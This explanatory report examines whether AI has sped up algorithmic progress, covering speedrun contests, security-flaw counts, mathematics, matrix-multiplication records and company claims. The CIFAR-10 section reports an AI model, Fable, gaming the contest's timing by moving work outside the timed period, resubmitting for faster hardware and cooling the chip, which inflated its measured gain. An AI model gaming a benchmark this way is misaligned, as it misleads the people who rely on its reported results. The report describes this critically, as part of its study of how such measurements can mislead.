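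METR plotted the data and looked for a bend in each curve, and it calls its observations "very loose". AI agents gathered the data, which included the errors already noted in the Gurobi and Hutter Prize figures. Those errors concern 2024 and 2025, so correcting them doesn't reveal an acceleration in 2026.

A bigger weakness is that three of the seven series (Gurobi, the Hutter Prize and the matrix exponent) had no new entries after January 2026. Gaps that long are normal in all three, so these are almost no evidence for or against an acceleration in 2026.

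The result still surprised METR. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported improving the best known result on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. METR would have expected such a method to speed up progress in general.

### Software flaws and mathematics

METR made the same comparison for reports of security flaws in software, where the change was obvious. The table scales the 2026 counts up to a full year to compare them with 2025.

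| Software | Flaws reported in 2025 | Flaws reported in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8-fold | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11-fold | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8-fold | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5-fold | 1.3% |

Many, but not all, of the new reports concern minor flaws. In cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, flaws rated above the lowest severity rose from 2 to 14. VulnCheck, which tracks flaws that attackers exploit, counted only 10 percent more of them in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while reported flaws rose by 45 percent. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, so this gap may narrow.

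In mathematics, METR considers an acceleration likely but hard to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to the main preprint server averaged 368 in 2025 and reached 743 in July 2026. A count of papers is a poor measure of their value, so METR also checked several published lists of open problems. AI helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, though one of the three solutions settles only half of its problem. There is a clearer rise in solutions to the long list of problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but METR had to guess many of the solution dates and cannot explain why the rise began in 2024.

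METR suggests several reasons why the results for algorithms might differ from those for software flaws. People may have spent far more on finding flaws, language models may be better suited to that task, companies may keep new algorithms secret, or the data on algorithms may be worse. The spending explanation is plausible, since Anthropic alone pledged up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing flaws.

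Flaws and algorithms are also counted differently. Every new flaw found in a program counts, and large programs contain many, but a new algorithm enters a record table only if it beats every earlier one. In the simplest model, where attempts at a problem are independent and equally likely to be the best, the second thousand attempts together produce about 0.7 new records on average. Real contestants do better because they build on earlier entries, but doubling the number of attempts should still increase the number of flaws found by more than the number of records.

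### The nanoGPT speedrun

Two of METR's series include records set with the help of AI. In the nanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips until its loss on a collection of web text falls to 3.28. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) sets few other rules. Contestants may not change the stream of text. Because results vary between runs, they must also submit enough runs to show at the 1 percent significance level that the average loss meets the target.

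The baseline took 45 minutes in May 2024. The table divides the progress since then into three periods. The record time rises slightly between the first two periods because Jordan tightened the timing rules.

| Period | Record at start | Record at end | Speed-up | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 min | 2.93 min | 15-fold | 2 months |
| February 2025 to March 2026 | 3.00 min | 1.43 min | 2.1-fold | 13 months |
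| March to June 2026 | 1.43 min | 1.29 min | 1.1-fold | about 19 months |

According to METR, the middle period had little progress until August 2025 and regular progress from September, so the halving time from September to March was probably six or seven months. Those months show a sharp acceleration compared with the first half of 2025 but a slowdown compared with 2024. The recent burst began before January 2026 and seems to have faded by June.

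The early gains were fast because contestants were catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026 with the help of an AI assistant. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted techniques by a further factor of 3.0, and ideas invented for the contest by a further factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records introduced a new idea, compared with a third of the later ones. The most influential new idea was Muon, an optimiser that developers have since used in much larger models.

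The burst in late 2025 seems to have come from many small improvements rather than one breakthrough. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes, each estimated to have saved 0.5 to 4 seconds. One of the larger savings came from a new version of a public software library. The list is consistent with ordinary human work, but also with uncredited use of AI.

The official history credits four of the 77 records jointly to a human and an AI system. Systems from the companies Hiverge, Intology, Aster Lab and Dualverse AI improved how the chips share work, how programs use memory, and the training settings. Dualverse AI's system also discovered that the compiled program had been ignoring one setting for months, which the human contestants had missed. METR rated none of the four ideas as deep, but recent human records were not clearly deeper. Nobody has published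 how much computation the systems used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed them.

The latest time found is 77.34 seconds, from June 2026. Wang (2026) reports that the AI company Recursive reached it with an automated system, improving on a record of 79.7 seconds. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that proposes an idea, writes the code, runs the experiment and uses the result to choose the next idea. Measured in halvings of the time, this 3 percent gain is less than 1 percent of the total improvement since May 2024. By August, METR had counted five contributions from AI, which together were a fairly small share of the progress.

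Agents have also had some success on a separate track, where contestants try to reduce the number of training steps and may change little besides the optimiser. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in two weeks, using some 14,000 chip-hours. The better agent needed 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990.

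### A baseline for training GPT-2

The contest is too recent to provide a baseline from before AI tools. But it starts from a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, so several researchers have extended the series back to that year.

Their estimates differ widely. METR cites one estimate that training time on fixed hardware fell about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, and another that cost fell about 75-fold. These are gains of 155 and 85 percent a year. In its August note, METR calls the 700-fold figure a gain in compute efficiency, but according to its earlier analysis, the figure includes ways of getting more work out of the same chip, such as less precise arithmetic.

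An independent calculation gives some support to the lower estimate. Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), calculated that the cost of training the largest GPT-2 model fell about 600-fold, from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. Part of that drop came from cheaper hardware. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up to the MIT ablation study, estimates that hardware became about 10 times cheaper per operation, which leaves a gain of about 60-fold from better methods and training text.

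The same follow-up estimates that the number of operations needed, with the training text and model size fixed, fell by a factor of 1.61 a year from 2019 to 2026. According to it, progress on the contest has recently sped up, but contestants have tuned their programs to this one model size. The baselines range from 61 to 155 percent a year depending on whether they count operations, time or money, so a test for acceleration has to specify which one it uses.

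### The CIFAR-10 speedrun

CIFAR-10 is a public collection of small photographs in ten categories. Contestants try to train a network to classify them with 94 percent accuracy in the least time on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The early times come from *hlb-CIFAR10*, a project that once held the record, and from Jordan's 3.29-second entry (*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, 2024).

| Entry | Training time | Speed-up over the previous entry | AI system |
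|---|---|---|---|
| *hlb-CIFAR10*, first version | 18.1 s | – | none credited |
| *hlb-CIFAR10*, last record | 6.3 s | 2.9-fold | none credited |
| Jordan, April 2024 | 3.29 s | 1.9-fold | none credited |
| Jordan, later version | 2.59 s | 27% | none credited |
| Hiverge | 1.98 s | 31% | Hiverge's own |
| Fulcrum (not acknowledged) | 1.83 s | 8% | Claude Fable 5 |

Hiverge's record is the latest the contest has acknowledged. It accounts for about 12 percent of the halvings in training time since the 18.1-second version, a much larger share than any AI entry achieved in the nanoGPT contest. But people had achieved larger speed-ups earlier, and the two AI entries together made training only 1.4 times faster.

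The last entry comes from an experiment by Fulcrum, a group developing tests of AI research ability. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that the group ran three AI models five times each, without internet access and with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. Only Fable improved on Hiverge's program. Fable's version trained the network first on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on 28 × 28, and finally at full size. Smaller images contain less information, so training needs slightly more passes, but the early passes take much less time. Engineers had long used this method on larger photographs, but nobody had used it in the public CIFAR-10 records.

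The automatic scoring credited Fable with a 22 percent improvement, but the improvement in the best run was only 7.6 percent after Fulcrum removed the tricks. Fable had moved some of the preparation outside the timed period, resubmitted the same program to try to get a faster machine, and let the chip cool for a minute before each run.

The two other models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could not beat Hiverge's program, so Fulcrum gave them Jordan's older one. They improved it by about 23 percent, mostly by shortening the training. But Fulcrum had earlier lengthened the training to make the program reliably reach 94 percent, and the models partly reversed that change. All three models had also memorised earlier solutions. An automatic count of improvements would have made AI progress look much faster than it was.

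### Counting records for the matrix exponent

METR's data on the matrix exponent ended in 2024, but five new bounds followed in 2026. Two came from OpenAI, and three were refinements of the laser method, one from Dupont and colleagues in August and two from BSD and Zadeh in October. Only OpenAI's two bounds and the August bound were outright records, so the year's total is three whether we count records or laser-method improvements.

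From 2010 to 2025 there were seven records in 16 years, a rate of λ = 0.44 a year. If records arrive independently and at random, the probability of three or more in one year is

1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.01

A probability of 1 percent looks like strong evidence of an acceleration, but it depends on the baseline period.

| Baseline | Records | Rate per year | Chance of three or more in one year |
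|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1990 | 7 in 13 years | 0.54 | 1.7% |
| 1991–2025 | 7 in 35 years | 0.20 | 0.1% |
| 2010–2025 | 7 in 16 years | 0.44 | 1.0% |
| 2021–2025 | 4 in 5 years | 0.80 | 4.7% |

The most recent period is probably the fairest comparison, because researchers were still exploiting the 2023 advance in the laser method, so more records were likely even without AI. At that period's rate, about one year in twenty would have three or more records.

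The three results are also not independent. Zadeh used Dupont and colleagues' published formulation of the problem, and he and BSD published within a day of each other. If the three laser-method bounds count as one burst, the chance of at least one burst in a year is 35 percent at the 2010–2025 rate and 55 percent at the 2021–2025 rate. OpenAI's two bounds came within days of each other, so counting them separately also exaggerates the evidence.

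Choosing the test after seeing the results weakens it further. METR followed seven series, and an analyst could test either the number or the size of the improvements in each, which makes 14 possible tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would be a 13 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁴) that at least one would give a result with a probability of 1 percent or less. For a 5 percent threshold, the chance would be about half.

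For matrices with a million rows, the three laser-method bounds together reduce the work by only about 0.25 percent, slightly less than the 2024 record did alone, so by this measure progress with the laser method did not speed up. By contrast, OpenAI's bound of 2.25 reduces the work 5.3-fold. Only the 1981 record was a larger jump in the 56 years from 1970 to 2025, so a jump of this size had about a 2 percent chance of occurring in any given year.

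METR's conclusion that the exponent shows no acceleration is therefore out of date, but one jump does not establish a faster rate. The best reason to credit AI is that OpenAI's proof was machine-generated, which is much stronger evidence than the date of the result. Whether such jumps will now come more often cannot be predicted from the 2026 record.

### Gains inside companies

METR's note covers only public discoveries, and AI companies have good reasons to keep theirs secret. Some of the gains they have announced never appeared in any of the seven series. Besides the faster matrix operation in Gemini's training, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) lists three gains inside Google:

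- a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers, on average, 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources;
- a speed-up of up to 32.5 percent in FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models;
- a simpler circuit for a future Google chip.

By May 2025, the company had used the scheduling rule for more than a year, so AI was improving Google's algorithms by early 2024 at the latest. AlphaEvolve also cut the time engineers needed to tune a routine from weeks to days.

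The Gemini speed-up shows why a large gain on one routine can have little effect overall. Making the operation 23 percent faster cut its running time by about 19 percent, but total training time by only 1 percent. The operation had therefore taken up only about 5 percent of training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Google has announced a single saving of 1 percent from AI. Before AI tools, the computation needed to train a language model to a given loss fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. At that pace, ordinary progress saves 1 percent in less than four days. To double the pace, AI would have to contribute the equivalent of about 99 savings of 1 percent every year.

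OpenAI has announced a larger gain. In a statement quoted by METR, it said that GPT-5.6 Sol ran the training of a component that helps a language model produce text faster, and that this raised efficiency by more than 15 percent. The cost of running models at a fixed level of ability has fallen about 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware, so a 15 percent gain equals about six weeks of normal progress. Several such gains a year from AI would speed up a company's progress noticeably, but OpenAI's statement describes only one.

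There is better evidence that AI has made people in these companies more productive:

- METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) finds that agents inside AI companies complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, where progress is cheap to check.
- Epoch AI examined 41 main contributors to OpenAI's public Codex software. In the second quarter of 2026, they completed work worth more than 24 hours of unaided effort on 8 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier. AI models made these estimates, and Epoch AI treats them as an upper limit on the time saved.
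- OpenAI reports that each of its active experimenters ran more experiments in August 2026 than in any month since January 2025, but adds that its computing power had also grown a lot.

These figures all measure work done, not how fast algorithms improved. A company can run twice as many experiments without finding twice as many good ideas. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies among the biggest unknowns and ask the companies to publish it.

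Secrecy also can't explain every flat series. Stockfish is open source, and its contributors have no obvious reason to hide a stronger program. Anyone can submit a better solution to MIPLIB. If AI made algorithms in general much easier to improve, these projects should benefit unless few contributors use it. But companies may have better tools than the public. METR notes that Anthropic limited how much Fable 5 would help outside users with research on frontier language models.

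### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic can examine its own unpublished work, and in September 2026 it reported no sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. This is the most direct answer to the claim that a large acceleration is hidden inside the companies, but it is Anthropic's judgement of itself and covers no other company. It also does not rule out a smaller effect, such as a 50 percent speed-up, which would still matter a great deal over several years.

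Another estimate seems to contradict it. Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of the company's researchers. He adds that others at METR disagree.

Both claims could be true, because a researcher's output and the pace of progress are different things. In the Stockfish record, doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only 31 percent. If research at Anthropic followed the same pattern, a doubling of effort would fall well short of the threshold, and a fourfold increase would speed up progress by only about 70 percent. A twofold speed-up would take almost six times the effort. Stockfish may be a poor guide to AI research, but the calculation shows that output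 can rise much more than the pace of progress.

A twofold threshold also needs a baseline. Doubling the pace means making two years of normal progress in one, so the yearly gain is squared. A company would need a 7.3-fold gain in a year if the baseline were 2.7-fold, 2.6-fold if it were 1.6-fold, and 100-fold if it were 10-fold. A company that measured a 7.3-fold gain could therefore report a fourfold acceleration, a twofold one or a slowdown, depending on which published baseline it used.

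To attribute an acceleration to AI, an analyst also has to estimate how fast progress would have been with the same staff and computers but without AI. This is necessary because companies have hired more researchers and bought more computers while adopting AI tools, and some methods save more computation in larger training runs.

### How large a change would show

A large acceleration should show quickly in a smooth series. With METR's error corrected, Gurobi's last four annual releases gained an average of 10.7 percent on mixed-integer problems. Given the spread of those gains, the next release would have to gain about 18 percent, roughly 70 percent more than the average, to stand out at the 5 percent significance level. A 25 percent rise in the pace would take more than a dozen annual releases to detect, assuming nothing else changed. These figures are rough because they are based on only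 four releases.

When a series improves in jumps, the number of jumps limits how well anyone can detect a change in their rate. The table shows how long a higher rate would have to last for a test at the 5 percent level to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The baselines are the matrix exponent's rate in 2010–2025 and the rate for the 113 textbook algorithm families in the 2010s, when about eight of them improved.

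| Increase in the rate | Improvements expected at the old rate | Matrix exponent | Textbook families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10 | 23 years | 13 years |
| 3-fold | 3 | 7 years | 4 years |
| 5-fold | 1.2 | 2.7 years | 1.5 years |

The calculation assumes that improvements arrive independently, but records tend to come in clusters, so the real waits would be longer. METR's note covered a little over seven months after January 2026, which was too short to detect even a fivefold increase in either of these series. The lack of a visible change is therefore not evidence that AI had no effect.

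Tracking more problems shortens the time needed to detect an acceleration, if the analyst chooses the problems in advance and excludes any whose best algorithm has reached a proven limit. With a hundred unrelated problems that each improve about once a decade, about ten improvements a year would be normal, and a doubling of that rate would probably be detectable within twelve months.

A controlled experiment can be faster still. METR's research notes describe a November 2026 pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make the same training program run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, so a difference in results should reflect the model rather than the participants' skill or the difficulty of the problem. Everyone had an AI model, so the pilot can measure only the difference between the two models. Measuring the full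 effect of AI would require a group without it.
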